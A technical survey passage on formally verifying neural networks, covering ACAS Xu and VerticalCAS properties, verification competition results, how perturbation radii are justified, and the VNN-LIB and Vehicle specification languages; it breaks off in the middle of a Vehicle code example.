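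The version consists of 45 networks, each with five physical inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possibilities). It then selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Each describes a region of inputs and a condition that the scores must meet throughout it. For example, when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise "strong right". Under property 2, "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is distant and much slower.

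*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* compares several verifiers on Property 2. On eleven of the networks, the paper's method proves the property for four and finds violations in seven, taking less than eight seconds for each. Reluplex took more than four hours on one of these networks.

The verdicts do not all agree, although complete verifiers should never contradict one another. For network N₁₇, Reluplex reports a violation where the five other methods report a proof. For N₁₅, only ReluVal reports a proof, but its listed time of 387.48 seconds is identical to its time for N₁₈, so this is probably a copying error. A reported proof is much harder to check than a reported violation, which anyone can check by running the network on the counterexample.

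None of this establishes whether the aircraft stay apart. A network that violates Property 2 may only advise a needless turn while the other aircraft is far away. Even if a network satisfies all ten properties, it may still give a series of advisories that each look sensible but together lead to a collision, because no property refers to where the aircraft will be next. Testing sequences of advisories is difficult because five advisories allow about 95 trillion sequences of twenty, and ISO/IEC warn in the draft of Part 3 that statistical methods can miss the ones that lead to unsafe states.

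### Putting the aircraft in the loop

A closed-loop version of a related system, VerticalCAS, is one of the test problems in a yearly "friendly competition" for verification tools, whose latest results are in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. VerticalCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend instead of turning. It has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and issues a new advisory every second. (The report gives the required climb rates as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound; it must mean feet per minute.)

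At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it. The property requires a vertical distance of more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. Some tools can't handle this choice efficiently, so Sasaki and colleagues also allow two simplified versions, in which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

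| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

No network could have prevented the violations in the last two rows. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that is descending at 25.5 feet per second and immediately pulls up that hard still loses 51 − 21.5 = 29.5 feet in two seconds. If the intruder started 129 feet below, it is then 99.5 feet below, and the property has failed. At 22.5 feet per second, the same manoeuvre keeps the aircraft about 105 feet apart, so the violation in the second row depends on the advisories and on the pilot's response to them.

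The "worst" pilot in these proofs makes the worst choice for the next second, which is not always the worst choice for the whole encounter. A weak response now, for example, may trigger a stronger advisory a second later. A proof for this pilot therefore does not cover every sequence of choices that the original property allows.

The unsafe set also includes states that are not near mid-air collisions. Sasaki and colleagues define a near mid-air collision as separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally, but the property checks only the vertical distance. When the ten seconds end, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

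### What the tools can and cannot prove

The 2026 competition had four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, and twelve plants. Most of the plants follow a differential equation, while the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. The tool therefore has to enclose every state the plant passes through, including those between readings.

| Plant | State variables | Time covered | Best result |
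|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | 5 s and 20 s | proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | proved |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | depends on start and pilot |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s and 0.4 s | one controller proved, one violated |
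| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved |
| Navigating robot | 4 | 6 s | proved for both controllers |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s | proved for a smaller initial set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | open for the full initial set |

These systems are small, with at most 12 state variables in a plant and at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers in a controller. The longest proof over a full initial set covers 20 seconds, and every property applies only to a finite period. The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, though JuliaReach has become faster.

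The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor safe in 33 seconds, while the two unsolved plants have only four variables each. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the network makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds, and each decision can make the computed set a little too large. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

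For the docking spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear safety rule, which lowers the permitted speed as the spacecraft gets closer. In the worst corner of the initial set, the spacecraft is also already close to the limit, moving at 0.396 metres per second when 0.403 is allowed, so even a slight overestimate produces an apparent violation. JuliaReach found a proof when it halved the range of initial velocities.

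Tools can often prove more by splitting the initial set, but the analysis takes longer. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which has a trillionth of the volume. A summary could report both results as "quadrotor verified", so an assessor has to check the initial set.

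The model of the loop can change a verdict too. Three tools proved the single pendulum safe with a network that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the network responds continuously, and under that assumption it found a run that violates the property. The network and the pendulum were the same in both cases. (For attitude control, the text of the report says that immrax found a proof, but the results table lists a violation.)

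The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 states that a network's robustness helps keep the agent from drifting into a predefined set of states. Robust training can also make a controller easier to verify, as it did for the navigating robot. The robot has two controllers, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA proved that both avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, but took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

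## Choosing and justifying the size of a perturbation

Most of the properties so far contain a radius ε, and a verifier will accept any number for it. If the radius is too small, the proof leaves out changes that will occur in use. If it is too large, the proof can guarantee wrong answers, as the section on stability showed. The developer therefore has to justify the number, but many published proofs use a customary value instead.

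### A number without a unit

"ε = 0.1" does not define a perturbation set until the developer also states the distance, the scale of the input values and the point in the processing chain where the change enters. A common radius for small colour photographs is eight brightness steps of an 8-bit image. The same change has several sizes:

| How the developer expresses it | Size |
|---|---|
| 8-bit brightness steps | 8 |
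| Values from 0 to 1 | 8/255, or 0.031 |
| Values from −1 to 1 | 0.063 |
| Values from 0 to 1, divided by a standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.157 |
| Euclidean distance from the centre to a corner of the box, for 3,072 values from 0 to 1 | 1.74 |

The last figure is 0.031 times the square root of 3,072, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Many developers divide the pixel values by a standard deviation before they enter the network, often using a different one each for red, green and blue. When these differ, a cube of pixel changes becomes a box with three different side lengths.

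Early papers already measured perturbations on different scales. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a radius of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image in the attacked network's own input units. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the same radius would be nearly two steps.

The same radius permits very different changes under different distances. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses three radii for the handwritten digits of MNIST: 0.3 under L∞, 2.0 under the Euclidean distance and 10 under L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Under the L∞ radius, every pixel can change by up to 0.3. The Euclidean radius allows four pixels to turn from black to white, but a change spread evenly over all 784 pixels can alter each by only about 0.07. In *FocusBranch* (2026), ε is the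 number of pixels that may take any value, so ε = 3 on colour photographs frees nine input values, three per pixel.

The size of a perturbation depends on where in the processing chain it is measured. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses a radius of 0.005 for photographs already shrunk and cropped to 64 by 64 pixels. If shrinking averages four camera pixels into one, a change of 0.02 in one camera pixel becomes 0.005 at the network's input. To apply a proof to the camera, someone has to work back through every such step.

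### Where the customary radii came from

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes too small for the sensor or the file to record. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so this argument supports a radius of less than 1/255. For MNIST they used a radius of 0.25 and justified it informally from the task. Each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with perturbations within a range of width 0.5, and people can still read the altered digits.

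Researchers took what became the standard perturbation sizes, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes), from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Mądry and colleagues use the perturbation set to express an attacker's power, and hold that it should capture which images look alike to people. They chose L∞ as a natural notion that others had already studied, and left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

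The radius 0.3 may have stayed in use partly because of a limit in the training method. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports failed attempts to train the MNIST network at larger radii, and adds that the distortion at those radii is clearly visible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that training fails at about 0.35. The first uses of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10 are harder to trace. None of the reasons given for 0.25, 0.3 or 8/255 refers to a particular product or to the harm an error would cause.

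Later papers often justify their choice of perturbation by citing earlier practice. Yang and colleagues set a radius of 0.031 for CIFAR-10, "following" earlier work. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) mentions sensor noise as a reason to verify networks, but follows other research in using the L∞ norm. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses radii that either lie within ranges common in earlier verification work or were found by trying out values.

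The limits of the tools also influence the choice. Athavale and colleagues proved their relaxed global property for the activity-recognition network at ε = 0.001 for every confidence threshold of 0.6 or higher. At ε = 0.01, their tool ran out of time or memory for thresholds of 0.8 and below. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) searches between 0.001 and 0.4 for radii near the point where the solver's answer changes. This is a sensible way to find hard test problems for a solver, but the resulting radii are not based on how the network will be used.

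*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead looks for the maximal radius around each input. Because that radius is a measurement of the network, an assessor needs a separate requirement to judge whether it is large enough.

### Five routes to a justified radius

| Starting point | How it leads to a radius | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The set holds nearly all the noise that occurs | The measured noise model still holds in use |
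| Distance between classes | The radius stays below half the smallest distance | The samples represent their classes, and the distance reflects meaning |
| Human perception | People don't notice the change, or still give the same label | Human judgement is the right standard for the task |
| Hazard analysis | The developer works back from the largest tolerable output error | The analysis has found the relevant hazards and set the right margin |
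| Attacker's budget | The set holds every change that the attacker can make | The attacker has no other means |

Sensor noise sets a minimum for the radius, while the distance between classes and perception set a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no radius is suitable, and the developer needs a better sensor or a different kind of perturbation set.

### Working from sensor noise

Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 3,072 values in a frame. Each value has a probability of about 0.999937 of staying within 4σ of its true value, so the probability that they all do is 0.999937^3,072, or about 82%.

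| Half-width of the box | Share of frames inside |
|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.02% |
| 4σ | 82% |
| 5σ | 99.8% |
| 6σ | 99.9994% |

Three standard deviations cover nearly all individual values but far fewer whole frames, because a single value outside the box puts the frame outside it. A 5σ box covers about 99.8% of frames, which may still be too few. At 30 frames a second, a frame falls outside the 5σ box about every 19 seconds, and outside the 6σ box about every hour and a half. If σ is one brightness step, the 5σ radius is 5/255. The customary 8/255 would be the 5σ radius for a camera with a σ of 1.6 steps.

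These figures assume the box is centred on the noise-free image, but a test photograph already contains noise. The difference between two recordings of the same scene has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. A 5σ box centred on a recorded image therefore holds only about 29% of new recordings, and the developer needs a box of about 7.1σ to raise that share back to 99.8%.

Correlation between Gaussian pixel errors can only raise the share of frames inside the box, so assuming independence does not overstate that share. Non-Gaussian errors are a more serious problem. For example, a pixel stuck at white may lie outside any such box in every frame. If bright pixels are noisier than dark ones, each pixel needs its own half-width.

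A proof over the box also covers deliberate changes to the input, which can have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a single linear unit. If the unit has n weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the worst direction moves its sum by εmn. If the directions are random and the weights are equal in size, the sum typically moves by εm√n. With 3,072 inputs, the worst-case movement is about 55 times the typical one. They also trained a digit classifier on images with random noise added, and it still misclassified 86% to 90% of deliberately altered digits.

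A network can thus fail the proof and still work acceptably with the noise its camera produces. If random noise is the only concern, a statistical method may be more direct. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box and derive a bound on its mean squared error that holds with high probability for a given perturbation.

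### Distance between classes

If two images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, their perturbation sets overlap, and no classifier can be both correct and stable on both sets. Yang and colleagues checked for this in four image datasets by finding the nearest training image with a different label for each image, using L∞ distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Image set | Customary ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance |
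|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

They first removed a few bad examples. One SVHN image, for instance, appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5.

All four sets pass the test at the customary radius. Yang and colleagues also prove that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is correct on every input less than r from an example. Such an input is less than r from that example's class and more than r from any other. So accuracy and robustness at this radius are compatible on these sets, although the proof doesn't provide a way to train a network that achieves both.

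The test is a weak justification for a radius. When Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with random labels, the smallest distances shrank to 0.231 on MNIST and 0.098 on CIFAR-10. Both still exceed 2ε at the customary radii, so a data set can pass even when its labels are random. The distances are large partly because any two images differ a lot in at least one pixel.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that separated classes can also be scattered, so a sample far from every other class may still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found that only eight of thirteen other data sets were separated as they stood, and the worst needed 32% of its points removed. The required r was just 0.00001, which would hardly justify any useful radius.

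### When people see a different class

Human perception can limit the size of a perturbation in two ways. The stricter limit requires that nobody notice the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the radius of a well-known attack as small enough "to be undetectable". The looser limit, which Goodfellow and colleagues used for MNIST, requires only that people still read the same digit.

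*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested the looser limit with 40 human evaluators. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and made the original as similar to it as the radius permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Each evaluator labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label.

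| L∞ radius | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All evaluators gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, so the label changes come from the alterations, and 0.3 is already too large for some digits. Yet 0.3 passes the class-separation test, since 0.6 is below 0.737. The test compares only images in the data set, so it cannot detect the altered digits. It may also allow changes that are too large for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, which is below the test's limit of 27/255, half the class distance.

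Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of the test digits at radius 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the evaluators only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but the property it established required the network to keep the original label even when people no longer gave that label, a failure they call excessive invariance.

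Training for robustness made networks worse at recognising when an alteration had changed the digit. Among the digits altered at 0.3 that people relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new label in 33% of cases, while a network trained to resist changes of 0.3 never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that robust networks were more vulnerable to such alterations than undefended ones.

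A smaller radius avoids the forced errors, but the distance still does not consistently match human labels. The smallest change that alters the class differs from image to image, so a single ε is too large for some digits and needlessly small for others. A distance that always agreed with human labels would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Before verification, a developer can ask people to label altered images near the proposed radius. The images should include deliberate alterations, since random noise of the same size rarely changes what people see.

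### Hazards and attackers

A hazard analysis can set ε by working back from the largest output error it allows. The braking-distance network in the section on sensitivity has an error of at most 0.95 metres at every speed in its range. Suppose the analysis allows a total error of 3 metres. The true distance changes by at most 4 metres for each extra metre per second, so a speed reading that is wrong by ε adds at most 4ε. This requires 0.95 + 4ε ≤ 3, so ε can be at most about 0.51 metres per second. The developer can compare this with the speed sensor's data sheet. There is no such simple calculation for a classifier, because the harm depends on which label replaces which.

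When a perturbation set represents an attacker's budget, its shape matters as much as its size. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, so a limit on the number of changed pixels describes the attack better than an L∞ bound. *FocusBranch* verified 99.8% of its candidate cases when three pixels could change freely and 86.6% when five could. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues' successful alterations of this kind changed about 26 pixels on average. Someone who can edit the image file has no reason to stop at 8/255 unless a person or a program would notice a larger change.

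A network protected under one distance may not be protected under another. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis in which networks defended under L∞ were less robust to changes in a few pixels than undefended networks.

### Rotation, brightness and blur

For many changes, a bound on a physical parameter is easier to justify than a bound on the distance between pixel values, because an engineer can measure the parameter, such as how far a camera mount tilts. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard uses a physical bound in an example where an image of a car must still be classified as a car when rotated by up to 5 degrees, but gives no reason for that limit.

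To encode a change in brightness, the developer puts an extra layer in front of the network that adds the same number b to every pixel. The verifier then searches over b alone. In the example network, the reference input becomes (0.6 + b, 0.2 + b). The difference between the inputs stays at 0.4, so y is 0.3 up to b = 0.1 and 0.5 − 2b above that. The label stays A for every b below 0.25, including all negative values. The L∞ radius was only 0.15 because its counterexample raises one input and lowers the other, which a change in brightness cannot do.

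Contrast works the same way, with a factor that multiplies every pixel. For blur, the layer can mix the sharp image with a blurred copy in a variable proportion. All of these are linear in the parameter, so the encoding is exact. If the width of the blur varies instead, the relation is not linear.

Rotation is also nonlinear. Rotating a 32-by-32-pixel image by 5 degrees moves a corner by about 1.9 pixels. Rotation can change a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white, so an L∞ box containing every rotation might need a radius close to 1. A box that large would contain almost every possible image.

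Splitting the range from −5 to 5 degrees into 100 intervals of a tenth of a degree solves this problem. Within each interval, no point moves more than 0.02 pixels from its position at the middle angle. If the program computes each rotated pixel by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels, this movement changes the pixel's brightness by at most 0.027. One hundred proofs at radius 0.027, each around the image rotated to the middle angle of one interval, therefore cover all the rotations. Verifiers can use fewer intervals if they bound each pixel with linear functions of the angle, which preserves some of the dependence between pixels.

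Wang and colleagues distinguish continuous parameters such as these from discrete ones such as shifts and occlusions. Shifts of up to two whole pixels in each direction produce only 25 images, so a developer can run the network on all of them. When two continuous parameters vary together, the developer must also consider the shape of the set, for example by deciding whether the largest rotation and the deepest shadow can occur together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shape needs no attention here because each parameter is a single number, but that holds only when one parameter varies at a time.

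If the rotated images also carry sensor noise of up to 5/255, that noise must be added to the radius of each of the 100 boxes, giving 0.027 + 0.020 = 0.047. NNLander-VeriF, the tool described in the section on domains, extends the parametric approach from rotations of a flat image to the position of a camera.

### What ISO/IEC ask developers to justify

The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 requires developers to identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness. It recommends ("should") a formal description of each type of perturbation, its variability and its intensity, with a justification. It requires ("shall") developers to set thresholds and justify their choice in the documentation.

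The draft requires developers to justify their thresholds but only recommends that they justify the radius. A threshold here is a pass mark, such as the largest acceptable drop in performance or the share of test cases that may fail. A developer who allows 1% of cases to fail must justify that figure but need not justify testing at 2/255 instead of 8/255, although the choice of radius may matter more. For adversarial robustness, ISO/IEC describe the error rate under a "fixed maximum input perturbation" without explaining how to choose the maximum.

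The developer also has some discretion over the thresholds. If she set none at the start of the project, she must define one during design and development, taking into account a baseline performance evaluation, so she may already know what the network can achieve. ISO/IEC also let her draw on existing knowledge and good practice, which could reintroduce benchmark conventions.

For choosing perturbations, the ISO/IEC draft also describes test noise as representing what can realistically occur, such as power-line interference in heart recordings. It suggests dividing the domain into conditions such as weather and lighting, or starting from failures in the field. Developers must also evaluate meaningful combinations of perturbations.

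Part 2 requires less, at least up to subclause 5.4.1, where the free preview ends. A stability criterion must state its input space, so an assessor can insist on seeing the radius, but these subclauses do not require the developer to explain it. Two later subclauses outside the preview, "Checking separability" (7.2.3) and "Measuring perturbation impact" (7.3.3), may require more.

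## Languages for writing neural network properties

A developer who has chosen a radius still has to write the property in a form that a verifier can read. Most verifiers take two files, one containing the network and the other the property. The usual format for the property is VNN-LIB. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) based VNN-LIB on SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers. For the network, they chose ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format for moving trained models between machine-learning frameworks.

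An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of operators with their weights. The example network uses three operators: a fully connected layer that computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, a ReLU, and a second fully connected layer that subtracts one result and 0.1 from the other. The VNN-LIB file contains no weights, so it has a definite meaning only when paired with a particular ONNX file.

### A query for the example network

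At ε = 0.14, x₁ lies between 0.46 and 0.74 and x₂ between 0.06 and 0.34. VNN-LIB numbers variables from zero, so x₁ becomes X_0, x₂ becomes X_1 and y becomes Y_0. Each operator stands in front of its arguments:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.46))
(assert (<= X_0 0.74))
(assert (>= X_1 0.06))
(assert (<= X_1 0.34))

(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
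```

The last line asserts the opposite of what the developer wants to prove. The verifier searches for an input that meets every assertion. If it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), there is no counterexample and the property holds. Here y never falls below 0.02, so the result is unsat. At ε = 0.2 the input bounds become 0.4 to 0.8 and 0 to 0.4, and the result is "sat", with a witness such as (0.4, 0.4), where y is −0.1.

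The property must be negated because a solver can search for a single input that violates it but cannot try every input. The statement "y is above 0 for every input in the box" is true exactly when no input in the box has y ≤ 0. VNN-LIB cannot express "for every input", so the developer has to do this conversion by hand. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists this among the format's weaknesses.

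Suppose she forgets the negation and writes `(> Y_0 0.0)`. At ε = 0.14 the verifier returns sat, possibly with the reference input itself as the witness, so a correct network appears to fail. The same mistake can make a wrong network appear to be proved correct. For x₁ between 0.1 and 0.3 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7, y is −0.1 everywhere and the network always outputs B. If the right answer there is A, the query without the negation returns unsat even though the network is wrong on every input in that region.

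Smaller errors in the query can also change the verdict. Ties go to B, so the counterexample condition must include y = 0. At ε = 0.15 the lowest value of y is exactly 0, so the query is sat with `<=` but unsat with `<`. With three classes, A wins if it beats both B and C, so the negation is that B *or* C scores at least as much as A. If a developer writes "and" instead, the verifier searches only for inputs on which both B and C score at least as much as A. It may find none, even if B alone does so on many inputs. In ACAS Xu, the lowest score wins, so the developer must reverse every comparison.

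The published descriptions of the format add to the risk. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output condition as one or more safe zones. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, under the rules of this yearly competition for verifiers, every file defines a counterexample. Demarchi and colleagues also give inconsistent limits in their example of a cruise controller. Its suggested acceleration must stay between −3 and 1 according to the formula, but between −1 and 3 according to the sentence explaining it. The formula is probably right, since cars brake harder than they accelerate, but a verifier would have accepted either version.

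### The faults of version 1.0

According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version of VNN-LIB can express too little and has no formal syntax, no types and no defined semantics. Without defined semantics, there is no rule for deriving the exact mathematical problem from a file.

Without a formal syntax, developers of verifiers wrote parsers that accept incompatible variants. Even the numbering of pixels can be ambiguous. Demarchi and colleagues allow a file to number the elements of an image in a single sequence, which they call row-major (row by row), but their formula numbers the elements column by column. Counting from zero in an image with two rows and three columns, the second pixel of the top row is number 1 in row-major order and number 2 by the formula. If the file's writer and the parser's writer choose different orders, the verifier puts the bounds on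 the wrong pixels and raises no error.

Sources disagree about the arithmetic in version 1.0. Roy and colleagues say that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one, whereas Ladner and colleagues say that the old one could not express linear constraints. SMT-LIB has arithmetic, so the disagreement is probably about what the tools accepted. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* documents a function that converts a VNN-LIB file into lists of lower and upper input bounds and a set of linear conditions on the outputs. This format cannot represent a condition that links an input to an output.

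Developers worked around such limits by changing the network. In one competition benchmark, the permitted output depended on the input, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. The designers of another, on power grids, built the sines and cosines of the physical constraints into the ONNX file. When a property involved two networks, or the same network twice, people merged the copies into one file. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents a solver from applying what it has derived about one copy to the other, and that the verified file is no longer the one that runs in the product.

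Version 1.0 files are also long. For a network with 792 inputs and ten classes, a robustness query that can be written in one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines, which makes the file hard for an assessor to check by eye.

### What version 2.0 adds

In December 2025, Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. A file now starts with a line that gives the VNN-LIB version, followed by a declaration of each network and then the assertions. Apart from the version line, the query for ε = 0.14 is:

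```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.46))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.74))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.06))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.34))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The declaration specifies a network that takes two real numbers and returns one. The user links the label `f` to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, so a developer can export the network again with different internal names without rewriting the query. Square brackets with one index per dimension replace the old numbering, which removes the dispute over rows and columns.

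The word `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the running program rounds (a later section covers the consequences). If the developer writes `float32` instead, the question is about 32-bit machine arithmetic. Many existing verifiers treat the numbers as real anyway, and Roy and colleagues preferred to have users authorise this explicitly rather than exclude those tools.

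A file can declare several networks, networks with several inputs or outputs, and values inside a network. The phrase `equal-to` marks a second copy of the same network, and `isomorphic-to` marks a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version. With two copies, the Lipschitz bound from the section on sensitivity fits into one query. For L = 2 and the L∞ distance, a counterexample is a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than twice the change in each coordinate:

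```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (> (- Y[0] W[0]) (* 2.0 (- X[0] V[0]))))
(assert (> (- Y[0] W[0]) (* 2.0 (- V[0] X[0]))))
(assert (> (- Y[0] W[0]) (* 2.0 (- X[1] V[1]))))
(assert (> (- Y[0] W[0]) (* 2.0 (- V[1] X[1]))))
```

This is unsat, because 2 is the network's exact Lipschitz constant. With 1.9 in place of 2.0 it is sat, because the inputs (0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3) give outputs of 0.3 and 0.1, which differ by 0.2, more than 1.9 times the input distance of 0.1.

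The type checker catches some mistakes, such as `X[2]` here, because X has only the elements 0 and 1. It also rejects any comparison between numbers of different types, which limits the new `isomorphic-to` feature. Engineers often compress a network by replacing its 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers, and `isomorphic-to` allows the two versions to have different types. But if their outputs have different types, no assertion can compare them directly unless the whole query uses `real`.

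A type checker cannot detect a missing negation, because both `(<= Y[0] 0.0)` and `(> Y[0] 0.0)` are well formed. The new grammar has "and" and "or" but neither "not" nor "for every", so developers still negate properties by hand.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the entire standard in Agda, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. This guards against contradictions between the rules and gives tool developers a precise definition they can use to prove their programs correct. The Agda version does not establish that any existing verifier follows that definition.

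### How the meaning depends on ONNX

Unlike an SMT-LIB file, which contains the whole problem, a VNN-LIB file refers to a network outside it. The meaning of that network depends on ONNX, whose developers keep changing its operators and have never given them a formal semantics. In 2024, the entire description of the convolution operator, the basis of most image networks, was one sentence saying that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output.

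Roy and colleagues deal with this by listing what any network format has to supply, including number types, a way to refer to values inside a network, the function each network computes, and rules for adding, multiplying and comparing numbers. They call such a package a *network theory* and define VNN-LIB relative to it. Each numbered set of ONNX operators (an opset) corresponds to one network theory.

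The query does not name the opset, so the verifier has to read it from the ONNX file. The same query can therefore pose a different problem if someone exports the network with another opset. For example, ONNX redefined softmax in opset 13. Given an array of shape 1 × 2 × 3, the older default normalizes all six numbers together so that they add up to 1, and the newer one normalizes each row of three separately. A query that requires a score above 0.5 could get a different answer under each default. If a query involves several networks with different opsets, the verifier should stop with an error.

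This division of labour is sensible, but the hardest part, a complete and exact network theory for ONNX, is still missing. The semantics of VNN-LIB is exact only when combined with an exact network theory. A working group has been preparing a safety-related profile of ONNX since 2024 but had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. Until the profile is released, an assessor should at least insist on a record of both version numbers, which people sometimes omit.

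### From the road to the input vector

A VNN-LIB query describes lists of numbers, but people want to make claims about cars and aircraft. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, calls the lack of a practical method for connecting the two the *embedding gap*. Its example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. A small network reads the current and previous measurements of the car's distance from the centre line and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

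They split the proof into three parts. The first is ordinary mathematics, which they carried out in Agda. It shows that the car stays on the road if the controller meets one condition. Whenever the current and previous readings are both within 3.25 metres of the centre (half the width of the road plus the sensor error), the controller's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The second part has to show that the verifier's query expresses this condition in metres, because the program rescales the readings from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1 before the network receives them. The third is a proof about the network, which a verifier can supply.

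Vehicle, the language that Daggitt and colleagues developed, automates this middle part. In the notation that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses for Vehicle, a full specification of the controller's condition is:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

normalise : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [2]
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

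safeInput : Tensor Rat [2] -> Bool
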